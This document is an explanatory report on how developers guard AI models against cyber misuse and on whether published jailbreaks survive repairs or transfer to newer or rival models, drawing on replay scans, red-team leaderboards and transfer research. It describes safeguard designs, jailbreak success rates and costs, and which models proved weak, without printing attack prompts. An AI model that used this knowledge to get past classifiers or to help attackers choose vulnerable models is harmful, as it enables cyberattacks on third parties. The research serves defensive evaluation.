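# Whether AI cyber safeguards survive published jailbreaks, and whether jailbreaks carry over to new models

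## How AI developers block cyber misuse, and what a jailbreak does

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write and analyse software, and the strongest can also find flaws that attackers could use to break into it. Developers therefore build cyber safeguards. They train models to decline harmful requests, and they run separate automated systems, called safety classifiers, that check requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards and obtains help the developer meant to withhold. Some jailbreaks become public, and developers respond by changing the model or its classifiers. To judge how dangerous a published jailbreak is, people need to know whether the safeguards still offer any protection after that, and whether a jailbreak made for one model also works on the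 next.

Two products released in 2026 illustrate these safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models named Sol, Terra and Luna, in July. Both now have successors. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5 is the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, and only vetted partners can use it. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, programs that use a flaw to run an attacker's code. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 per cent of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 per cent. The difference is roughly the capability that Fable 5's safeguards withhold on this task.

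### One request on its way through

Suppose an unverified user asks GPT-5.6 Sol to write ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The first safeguard is the model's own training to refuse such requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), company policy permits security education, debugging and the search for flaws in code when a person directs the work. It forbids advanced malware and long automated campaigns to find and attack flaws in other people's live systems. The refusal comes from the same network that would otherwise write the ransomware. This takes little extra compute because no second system has to run, but it also means that the user's wording can undermine the refusal.

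OpenAI runs a two-tier monitor around the model. A fast classifier scans the messages in every conversation for whether they concern cybersecurity (or biology and chemistry, which the same monitor covers), but not for whether they are harmful. Whatever it flags goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a language model trained to place an answer within a taxonomy of threats and block it if it falls in a high-risk part. For users outside OpenAI's vetted-access programme, the reasoner also blocks some help that the model's refusal training might allow, such as large-scale automated flaw-finding. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the two tiers together caught 80.6 per cent of the cyber cases.

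Sol and Terra, though not Luna, have a further part that OpenAI introduced with this release, the activation classifier. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, for every word or piece of a word. An activation classifier takes those numbers as its input instead of the text. In the simplest version, a linear probe, it multiplies each activation *a* by a fixed weight *w*, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold *t*, so that it raises a flag whenever

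*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ > *t*.

The developer fits the weights to examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. If OpenAI's activation classifiers raise a flag while Sol is writing the ransomware, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then either ends the answer or resumes it.

If a harmful answer gets past these safeguards, OpenAI can still act against the account. Automated systems look for suspicious patterns across conversations. An account that crosses a risk threshold gets a deeper review, sometimes by a person, and may lose access.

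Fable 5 handles the same request with similar safeguards in a slightly different order. The model has its own safety training. A probe on its activations screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on harmful exchanges altered to resemble the jailbreaks that most concerned it, then added attacks from automated red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard to find its weaknesses). It weighted the data towards long tasks in which the model operates software tools, because these make large-scale abuse possible. There is again a later review stage. When Anthropic announced the model, it said it would keep all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

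The need to limit computation explains much of this two-stage design. A strong classifier is itself a language model, and running it on every exchange takes a lot of computation. A probe reuses numbers that the main model has already computed, so a developer can run it on every exchange and set it to flag too much, leaving the stronger classifier to clear the false alarms. Anthropic modelled Fable 5's classifiers on a design introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), and put the extra computation for that design at about 1 per cent. The paper found that probes resisted jailbreaks about as well as small external classifiers did, and that the two picked up partly different signals, so combining them could be stronger than using either alone. These tests used a fixed collection of jailbreaks, which is weaker evidence about an attacker who adapts. The combined system flagged 0.05 per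 cent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier system.

The protections around a deployed model make up its safeguard stack. An extra layer helps to the extent that it catches requests the other layers miss. If two layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their misses are unrelated, one harmful request in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same requests, the second layer adds nothing. This is why OpenAI trains its models' refusals in biology separately from the classifiers for the same subject. One in a hundred is still a best case, because attackers search for requests that every layer misses.

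### Why cyber requests are hard to sort

Ransomware is an easy case because hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for it. But most security work is dual use, meaning it serves both defenders and attackers. Someone who submits a program and asks where its weak points are may maintain it or may be planning to attack it, and the two requests can be identical.

After Fable 5 came back from a suspension in June 2026, Anthropic published its scheme for sorting such requests into four categories.

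| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (a mock attack on a system, normally with its owner's consent), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better means of limiting access to known good actors |
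| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, security training | Allow; a block is probably a false alarm |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders also use some of the prohibited techniques. It puts these techniques in the top category because they help attackers far more than defenders, or because the possible damage is so great. The high-risk dual-use category is difficult to police because a professional penetration tester and a criminal hacker do much the same things, and a classifier reading the conversation can't reliably tell who the user is or whose permission they have.

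The line between high-risk and low-risk flaw-finding also moves, because it depends on uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with the model that existing tools would not have allowed. Several models may be able to find a flaw by the end of the year that only one can find this month, and the same request would then fall into a lower-risk category. OpenAI instead draws its line by scale and autonomy. It allows people to look for flaws with the model's help, but only vetted users may have the model search by itself for long periods.

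No classifier can sort these requests perfectly, so the developer has to choose which mistakes to accept. A classifier typically produces a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the system blocks a request. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately sets this threshold low so that the classifiers also block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. For Fable 5 it made the margin much larger than in any earlier release, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin can block ordinary work by programmers and defenders, but it also reduces the number of missed attacks. It also means that a prompt that gets just past the boundary is usually among the probably harmless requests, not the dangerous ones.

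### What counts as a jailbreak

Developers don't all define "jailbreak" the same way. In its system card's jailbreak evaluation, OpenAI means prompts that get around refusal training, and it tests the model without the full set of production safeguards. Anthropic means any deliberate way around the safeguards, including methods that rely on purpose-built software as well as wording. A prompt can therefore count as a jailbreak in OpenAI's test but fail in the finished product because a classifier blocks the answer. Any reported success rate should come with a note of which safeguards were active. For a deployed model, the relevant definition is the stricter one, under which a jailbreak must get past every active safeguard and produce the requested help.

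Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic calls a jailbreak "minor" if it unlocks only something within the safety margin that was probably harmless anyway. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour and little else, and it can be harmful if that behaviour is. A universal jailbreak works on many prohibited requests without changes for each one. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because a real intrusion takes many steps: finding a way in, gaining wider control, moving between machines, and getting data out. Someone with a narrow jailbreak has to find another for the next step.

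Long tasks are also harder to jailbreak, because the classifiers can block any step. If each step of a 200-step task had an independent 99 per cent chance of passing, all 200 would pass only about 13 per cent of the time. The steps are probably not independent, because a method that gets past a classifier once may well do so again, and universal jailbreaks exploit this. Some jailbreaks could also make the model less competent, and so less useful to an attacker. When OpenAI assesses a universal jailbreak, it therefore measures how many tasks the model still completes, over hundreds of interactions with software tools, on a public benchmark called CyberGym.

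A jailbreak transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was made for, whether a later version from the same developer or a different company's product. (OpenAI sometimes speaks of a jailbreak transferring from one task to another, which means the same as universality.) How far a jailbreak transfers affects how long it stays useful after publication, and to how many people.

### Four meanings of "survive"

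Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak for one of these models and the developer makes a repair, which is a change to the model or its classifiers intended to block that jailbreak. Whether the safeguard has survived depends on the standard it is expected to meet.

A newer system should at least block the exact jailbreak that became public. Testers can check this with a replay test, running known jailbreaks unchanged against the newer system. Developers can do well by this standard. For example, Anthropic reported that a retrained classifier stopped the technique behind Fable 5's suspension in more than 99 per cent of cases.

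Attackers can reword a published jailbreak, so a stricter test of a safeguard is whether it also blocks close variants. A classifier fitted too tightly to the reported examples may miss rephrased versions. Before GPT-5.6 went on sale, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported several universal jailbreaks to OpenAI. OpenAI reproduced those jailbreaks and worked to block them, but the institute still expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

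OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and Anthropic thinks that preventing them completely is probably impossible. Both companies aim to make new ones hard to find. Anthropic wants any that remain to be "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can detect them and step in before anyone uses them at scale, and it expects Fable 5's classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by leading experts. This difficulty is naturally measured in hours of skilled work or in computing time. Publishing a jailbreak undermines this defence because other people can then use it without repeating the search. They need almost no effort to do so until the developer fixes it, and afterwards the published method may still serve as a starting point for finding another.

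The last standard is whether the safeguards still prevent severe harm. OpenAI argues that serious damage requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the whole chain, so completing one step isn't enough. By this standard, a safeguard can survive a fully successful jailbreak if the jailbreak yields only what free tools already offer. This is also the hardest of the four standards to verify, because a year with no severe attack linked to the model might mean that the barriers held, that few capable attackers tried, or that nobody has yet traced an attack back to the model.

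These outcomes do not always occur together in practice, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. Asking whether a safeguard survives a jailbreak's publication therefore means asking whether exact copies then fail, whether variants fail, whether finding a new universal jailbreak still takes days of expert work, and whether attackers still fall short of serious damage. A jailbreak transfers if it obtains the same help from a successor, or from another developer's model, without rework. Replaying a jailbreak on a successor provides evidence about both exact copies and transfer, but little about variants and none about how much work a new search would take.

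### What a new version changes

A new release can change the model, the classifiers or both, and the version number alone is not enough to tell which. For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI mainly strengthened the classifiers around the model. For GPT-6 Astra, released that September, it built on those classifiers and also worked on the model's own refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to adjust its behaviour for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. An old jailbreak may therefore fail on Astra because of the model's refusals, the classifiers or the account's history, and only testing each layer separately would show which.

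A newer model is not always stricter about cyber requests than its predecessor. OpenAI scored its models on cyber requests drawn from real use, giving higher scores for safer behaviour. The score fell from 0.964 for GPT-5.4 to 0.928 for GPT-5.5, then rose to 0.981 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers have to retrain some safeguards for each new model. The weights in a probe fit the activations of one particular model, and a new model produces different activations, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each. A classifier that works only on text can move to the next model with little change. A developer can also replace a classifier without changing the model, as Anthropic did when it repaired Fable 5 at the end of June. A jailbreak that worked on Fable 5 in early June could therefore fail in July, even though the model was the same. Open-weight models, which anyone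 can download and run, are an exception, because the developer cannot change the copies already released or make users run a classifier.

The rules can also change. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, the company now lets every user search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches its users, because attackers more commonly work from compiled programs. It also reduced false alarms while keeping a wide safety margin. Someone who tries an old jailbreak for finding flaws in source code on Fable 5.1 may well get an answer, but the model would have given one without the jailbreak.

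## Old jailbreaks tried on new models

Replay tests are the most direct way to check whether a jailbreak works on a later version, and the published results differ sharply. In June 2026, a large collection of known jailbreaks failed almost entirely on Claude Fable 5. A month earlier, a public jailbreak for an older model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek worked every time on that model's successor.

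### Known jailbreaks on successive Claude models

The collection belongs to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, which pays researchers who find ways around models' safeguards. 0DIN tries each submission on every model the programme covers and pays for it if it scores at least 70 per cent in testing on any of them. It then turns the jailbreak into a "probe" that its scanner can run against any other model. When a developer releases a new model, 0DIN runs the whole collection against it.

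Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 jailbreaks from the catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The 11 successes on Fable 5 came within hours of its release and required no new research.

If 0DIN retried every jailbreak, at most 70 per cent of those that worked on Opus 4.7 also worked on Opus 4.8, and at most 12 per cent of those that worked on Opus 4.8 also worked on Fable 5. The actual transfer rates may be lower, because some of the 91 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 may have failed on Opus 4.7. If only 60 of them had worked on both, the transfer rate would be 60 out of 130, or 46 per cent.

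Hall does not give the size of the catalogue, but 0DIN keeps a page of results for each model. Its *claude-fable-5* page lists three scans totalling 5,049 probes and 33 successes, an average of 11 successes in 1,683 probes per scan, or 0.65 per cent. The catalogue was smaller when 0DIN tested Opus 4.7, at about 1,384 probes per run, so the 130 successes were about 9.4 per cent of it. From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5, the success rate therefore fell a little more steeply than the number of successes.

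Hall calls eleven "the floor, not the ceiling" because testing stopped when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June after a US export-control directive. The scans themselves were probably complete, because 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* give the same number of probes, 1,683, for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had not been withdrawn. Hall expected the count to rise once outside researchers could try their own techniques on Fable 5, which would be additional attacks rather than replays from the existing catalogue.

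Hall also writes that every Anthropic release blocks more of the techniques that worked on the one before. 0DIN's pages for older models do not support this. The average success rate was 3.5 per cent on the *claude-opus-4-5* page, 5.34 per cent on the *claude-opus-4-6* page and 11.26 per cent on the *claude-opus-4-7* page. It is unclear why the last figure is so much higher than the 6.1 per cent given by the totals on the same page (1,515 successes in 24,908 probes). On either figure, old jailbreaks worked more often on Opus 4.7 than on the two models before it, so Hall's series of three starts from a high success rate.

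| Claude model | Probes per run | Success rate of 0DIN's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | about 1,382 | 3.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | about 1,382 | 5.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | about 1,384 | 11.3% as 0DIN states it; 6.1% from its totals |
| Opus 4.8 | between the sizes above and below | about 5.4% to 6.6% (91 successes) |
| Fable 5 | 1,683 | 0.65% |

Most of the improvement came in one step, with Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, it was also the first model in the series for which flagged requests, on biology as well as cybersecurity, were redirected to Opus 4.8. The low number of successful jailbreaks may be due to the classifiers that trigger this switch, better refusals by Fable 5 itself, or both. 0DIN does not say how it scored replies from Opus 4.8, on which 91 of the same jailbreaks had worked.

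The way 0DIN builds its catalogue also favours new models. Each jailbreak was included because it worked on some model that existed at the time, so the catalogue lacks any that might be found by testing models released later. The success rate would probably fall somewhat on newer models even if safeguards had not improved. The rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 is more striking because this bias should have lowered the rate.

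The catalogue is also not limited to cyber requests or to published jailbreaks. Hall does not say what subjects the eleven successes concerned. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, paying customers get access to nearly 500 probes before the public learns of them. Developers have had less opportunity to fix jailbreaks that are still confidential, so the success rate for published ones alone could well be lower. 0DIN also sells the scanner that produces these figures, and Hall's article advertises it. The company therefore has a reason to stress that old jailbreaks still work, but little reason to invent a steep decline.

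### Fable 5 after its return

In most later tests of Fable 5, which used other methods, publicly known techniques did badly. In mid-July, after the model had returned, the nonprofit FAR.AI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,500 attacks on each model, built mostly from publicly available techniques. The testers rewrote these techniques because they expected developers to have blocked exact copies of widely shared prompts, so the exercise was closer to a test of variants than to a replay. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, including cyberattacks.

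They found no universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and none on the older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Given the Opus 4.8 result, many of the 91 jailbreaks 0DIN counted may have been narrow, or may have concerned subjects that Anthropic guards less closely than weapons and cyberattacks. A model can have many working jailbreaks and still be reasonably well protected in the fields that matter most.

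A test by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence comes closer to replaying old jailbreaks on new models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) applied a family of old, fixed jailbreak templates to 7,826 harmful requests, making 46,956 attempts on each of two models. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful. The attempts succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 (0.17 per cent) and 17 times on Fable 5 (0.04 per cent). Of these successes, 21 on Opus 4.8 and none on Fable 5 involved cyber requests.

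Franco did not run the templates on Fable 5.1, the next version, but did run two kinds of attack in which another AI model writes a new prompt for each request. These attacks succeeded on 5.76 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.8, 2.72 per cent against Fable 5 and 8.19 per cent against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was the least resistant overall, but Opus 4.8 was the least resistant on cyber requests. Out of about 1,450 cyber attempts on each model, 134 succeeded on Opus 4.8, 4 on Fable 5 and 17 on Fable 5.1. None of the attempts to obtain exploits succeeded on either Fable model.

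The direction of the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is more reliable than its size. Franco used a newer attacking model in the later round, which may have written better prompts. Fable 5 also replied to only 56.1 per cent of the attempts, compared with 76.4 per cent for Fable 5.1, and an empty reply cannot count as harmful. Part of the increase may come from Anthropic's decision to reduce false alarms. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that a jailbreak that failed on one version will fail on the next.

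### A DeepSeek jailbreak that needed no changes

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight model that DeepSeek also offers through its own online service. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported FAR.AI's tests of the model on requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every harmful request when the testers asked directly. They then tried a jailbreak made for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked without modification, with a 100 per cent success rate across the fields tested, and the testers put the effort at about 15 minutes.

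The contrast between the two results matters because developers and buyers often judge safety by whether a model refuses plain harmful requests, and V4-Pro scored perfectly on that measure. V4-Pro also kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding under the jailbreaks that FAR.AI tried, so an attacker would have lost little of the model's ability by using one.

This was one jailbreak, and Struppek and colleagues do not report how many other old ones they tried. Their test shows that a published jailbreak can transfer completely, but not how often that happens. 0DIN's scan shows how often old jailbreaks transfer to Claude, but leaves it fairly open whether any transfer completely, because Hall does not say how much each of the eleven jailbreaks unlocked. At least one old jailbreak also worked on Fable 5 on the day of its release, but the DeepSeek result is worse because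 a single jailbreak opened every field.

FAR.AI concludes that any updates DeepSeek made to the model's internal safeguards had not dealt with a publicly known weakness. All the tests ran through DeepSeek's official service, which it controls, so it could have put a classifier in front of the model or blocked that prompt. The open release of the model's files therefore does not explain why the jailbreak worked in this test, though it does affect what DeepSeek can do about the jailbreak now.

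### Why nobody can repair a released open-weight model

If DeepSeek retrains V4-Pro to refuse the jailbreak, it can replace the model on its own service, and every customer's request will then go to the repaired version. But anyone who downloaded the original files still has them, and DeepSeek can't change those copies. A model's files hold a fixed set of numbers, so running them on the same prompt next year will give much the same answers as today.

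The developer can publish a better version and hope that people switch. Many will, because newer models are usually more capable. But an attacker with a working jailbreak for the old model has a reason to keep using that model.

The other layers of the safeguard stack don't help much here. Someone running the model at home can leave out the safety classifiers, and the developer has no account to review or suspend. A company that hosts the model may add its own classifiers, but an attacker can go to another host. That leaves only the refusal training inside the model files, which stays as it was on the day of release. Struppek and colleagues point out that one fixed jailbreak can work for many requests, so sharing it lets people with little skill misuse the model on a large scale indefinitely.

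In July 2026 two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot was about to release with open weights. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks. The damage it can do is limited mostly by its own ability. In 41 tasks involving flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so in six or seven out of ten.

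A published jailbreak for an open-weight model therefore loses value to attackers mainly as the model falls behind newer ones. By then a stronger open-weight model may have replaced it, but the old jailbreak may also work on that model, as it did for V3.2 and V4-Pro.

### OpenAI's regression tests

OpenAI routinely replays old jailbreaks when preparing a release. For GPT-6 Astra, it describes "regression testing", which checks that the safeguards still cover all the jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. The term comes from software engineering, where programmers rerun old tests after each change to see whether a fault has come back.

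OpenAI doesn't say how many of these jailbreaks there were or how often they worked. A success rate measured just before release would be of limited use, because a developer that repairs the system until old jailbreaks fail will get a close to perfect final result whatever the first result was. To learn how well jailbreaks transfer by themselves, outsiders would need the result from before those repairs. Regression testing does offer reasonable assurance on the narrowest standard, that exact copies of jailbreaks known to the developer should fail.

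Astra's refusal rate of 91.5 per cent, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from a different test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built fixed sets of jailbreak prompts by instructing other AI models to write prompts that would get past GPT models, then gave the same prompts to each model it tested. The production classifiers were off, so the figures measure only refusal training.

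This resembles a replay test, because the prompts targeted earlier models. Sol failed on 41 per cent of them and Astra on 8.5 per cent. At most about 21 per cent of the prompts that worked on Sol also worked on Astra, and the share is that high only if every prompt that worked on Astra also worked on Sol. For refusals alone, the drop in failures is a large improvement between two releases only two months apart.

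OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model. It expected low scores from Sol and its predecessor because it had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Astra would presumably have scored lower against an attacker that had practised on it. As a partial check against simple memorisation, half the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied none of the training data. OpenAI takes Astra's high scores as a sign that its robustness training worked, and the held-out attacker makes that more plausible. But both attackers belonged to OpenAI, and neither reproduces the jailbreaks that circulate in public.

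### The same jailbreaks on other developers' models

0DIN runs the jailbreaks in its catalogue on models from many companies, which gives some idea of how they fare across developers. In July 2026 it reported success rates of 62 per cent on Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 46 per cent on Llama 4 Maverick. The rate did not fall across three successive OpenAI models, at 34 per cent on GPT-5.2 and 36 per cent on both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. The average over 22 models was 18 per cent.

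The GPT-5.6 figure and FAR.AI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month measured different things. 0DIN counted each jailbreak that worked, on any subject, while FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that worked on most requests in a few dangerous fields, and found none. OpenAI's classifiers quite possibly blocked old jailbreaks on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry while the same jailbreaks still worked on other subjects, which would explain why the two results seem to conflict.

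0DIN also does not explain some changes in its figures. By September the average had fallen to 7.2 per cent over 26 models, and four of July's top five models, including GPT-5.6, were no longer in the top five. The fifth-placed model in September scored 14 per cent, so either a new scan of GPT-5.6 gave a far lower result or 0DIN had dropped it from the list. Until it is clear which happened, the flat series for OpenAI deserves less weight than its large number of probes might suggest.

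FAR.AI's July results show a similar spread between developers. Using random search, Timm and colleagues found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they found several hundred on each when experts guided the search. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, finding a universal jailbreak that worked for cyber requests on Grok 4.5 would cost an attacker about $24. The search found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, for which FAR.AI estimated that finding any universal jailbreak this way would likely cost more than $14,000. These estimates assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools, and they exclude methods that adapt to the target's replies.

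The experts had found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and found none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, including cyberattacks, the newer model was no better or worse, so a developer can evidently fix one field and leave the others vulnerable.

### Why the Claude and DeepSeek results differ

The obvious difference between the two companies is that Anthropic surrounds Fable 5 with classifiers, while FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro found no safeguard that held. The sudden drop in 0DIN's count at Fable 5 fits the explanation that classifiers block old jailbreaks, since Anthropic strengthened them with that release. The drop does not prove this, because Fable 5 is also a different model from Opus 4.8, with its own training, and 0DIN did not test the layers separately. Astra's results show that refusal training alone can block most prompts written to defeat earlier models.

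Open release is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The cloud company Ubicloud ran two sets of old jailbreak prompts from a public benchmark on a Claude model and three open-weight models. None of the prompts worked on Claude, on a Kimi model or on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the exception. A company can therefore release a model's files and still train it to refuse well-known jailbreaks, at least old ones that have been in circulation for years. (Ubicloud's prompts covered harmful requests in general, and good results on those do not guarantee anything about cyber requests, as the government tests of Kimi K3 make plain.)

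DeepSeek may not have trained V4-Pro against the jailbreaks published for V3.2. If so, it remains to be seen whether such training builds real resistance or only teaches models to recognise particular examples. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, offers some evidence. Newer models resisted jailbreaks better than older ones on HarmBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, and the improvement was almost as large on a new set that they were very unlikely to have seen in training. The researchers also trained two older models directly on HarmBench, but jailbreaks still succeeded against them 32.1 per cent of the time, compared with 19.8 per cent for the best newer models. Memorising requests is therefore a poor explanation for the general improvement. Newer models may still have learned to recognise familiar styles of jailbreak, since new requests can be made in familiar ways. Not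 all newer models resisted well, and both DeepSeek-v3 and the open-weight model Qwen-3-235B failed 63 per cent of the time.

Similarity between versions may also matter. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that reliable jailbreaks carry over more often between models built from the same base model. If V4-Pro is more similar to V3.2 than Fable 5 is to Opus 4.8, that may explain some of the contrast, rather than how hard each company worked on its safeguards.

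Finally, the testers asked different questions. 0DIN ran more than a thousand jailbreaks and counted the successes, while FAR.AI reported one public jailbreak that succeeded. A fair comparison would run the same set of jailbreaks on two pairs of models, DeepSeek-V3.2 with V4-Pro and Opus 4.8 with Fable 5, and record which jailbreaks worked on both models in each pair. Repeating the Fable 5 run with its classifiers switched off would then show how much of the protection comes from the classifiers and how much from the model's own refusals, but only Anthropic can arrange that.

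## Experiments on why jailbreaks carry over between models

Replay tests show that some jailbreaks carry over to a new model and many do not. These tests rarely show why, because two commercial models differ in data, training, size and safeguards at once. Researchers have looked for the causes mainly in open-weight models. They can run the same jailbreaks on dozens of these models, read the activations, and sometimes change one part of the training while keeping the rest fixed.

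### Early results and a first explanation

The best-known early demonstration that jailbreaks carry over between models is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023). They ran an automated search on open-weight models for strings of apparently meaningless text that made the models answer harmful requests. The strings also worked on closed models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* by Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) reports that strings made on the open-weight models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, and more than 85 per cent on GPT-3.5.

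Meade, Patel and Reddy found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) that adversarial strings transferred unreliably, especially to models with heavier safety training. In a 2024 discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, *jailbreak steering generalization*, a commenter asked why such strings had worked only about 3 per cent of the time on Vicuna when the original paper reported over 95 per cent. The researchers who ran the Vicuna test replied that they had reused existing strings instead of making new ones for that model and those requests, and had relied too much on the claim that the strings transfer.

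In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and a prompt can bring those goals into conflict. Safety training also covers fewer kinds of input than the model can handle, so it misses some harmful requests. If these gaps are the main cause, a jailbreak should transfer between models whose safety training has the same gap, and each developer should be able to stop it by training on the missing examples.

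### Predicting transfer from strength and similarity

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested a different idea. They asked whether two measurements could predict transfer: how well a jailbreak works on the model it comes from, and how similarly the two models represent ordinary text. (They presented a later version at the ICLR 2026 conference as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.)

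The researchers tested 20 open-weight models from three families, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. The models ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model answered the same 10,329 prompts ten times, which produced about two million answers in total. The prompts combined each of 33 known jailbreak methods with each of 313 harmful requests. Another language model scored every answer from 0, for a safe or irrelevant reply, to 1, for full help with the harmful request.

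The repetition was necessary because models answer with some randomness. For roughly a quarter of the prompts, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by at least 0.75. Angell and colleagues therefore defined two quantities from the scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀:

strength = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀) / 10

success = the largest of *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*₁₀

A jailbreak that works fully once in ten tries and fails the other nine times has a success of 1 but a strength of 0.1. Success measures the worst case for the developer, since an attacker can try again, while strength measures how reliably the jailbreak works.

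To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt, about four fifths of the way through the network. These activations place every prompt at a point in a space with many dimensions. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts whose points lay nearest, and then compared the lists from two models:

similarity = (neighbour links found in both models) / (neighbour links found in at least one)

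If two models shared 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their similarity would be 50/150, or 0.33. Values above 0.5 were rare. All the prompts were harmless, so refusals should have had little effect on the result.

They then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted whether it would work on another, counting a success score of at least 0.5 as working. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that worked on the second model had a higher strength on the first model than a randomly chosen one that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction.

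A jailbreak's strength predicted how well it transferred more accurately when the two models were more similar. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer. Results varied among dissimilar pairs, and strong jailbreaks still carried over well between some of them. High similarity is therefore a good warning sign, but a developer can't be confident that jailbreaks won't carry over just because two models are dissimilar.

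The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with size. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, so part of the trend may just reflect the difference between related and unrelated models. The AUROC measures whether the ranking of jailbreaks carries over, so a high value doesn't mean that most jailbreaks worked on both models.

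### Gaps in training or shared representations

Angell and colleagues argue that their results are evidence against gaps in safety training being the whole explanation. The way two models represent harmless prompts revealed a good deal about which jailbreaks they share, which would be unexpected if jailbreaks were accidents of each model's safety training. A further experiment, which changed the similarity between pairs of models, also supported a causal link between similarity and shared jailbreaks. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a weakness in how models represent text, and that similar models share this weakness. If they are right, training on missing examples one by one would leave the weakness in place, so they recommend putting more effort into classifiers outside the model.

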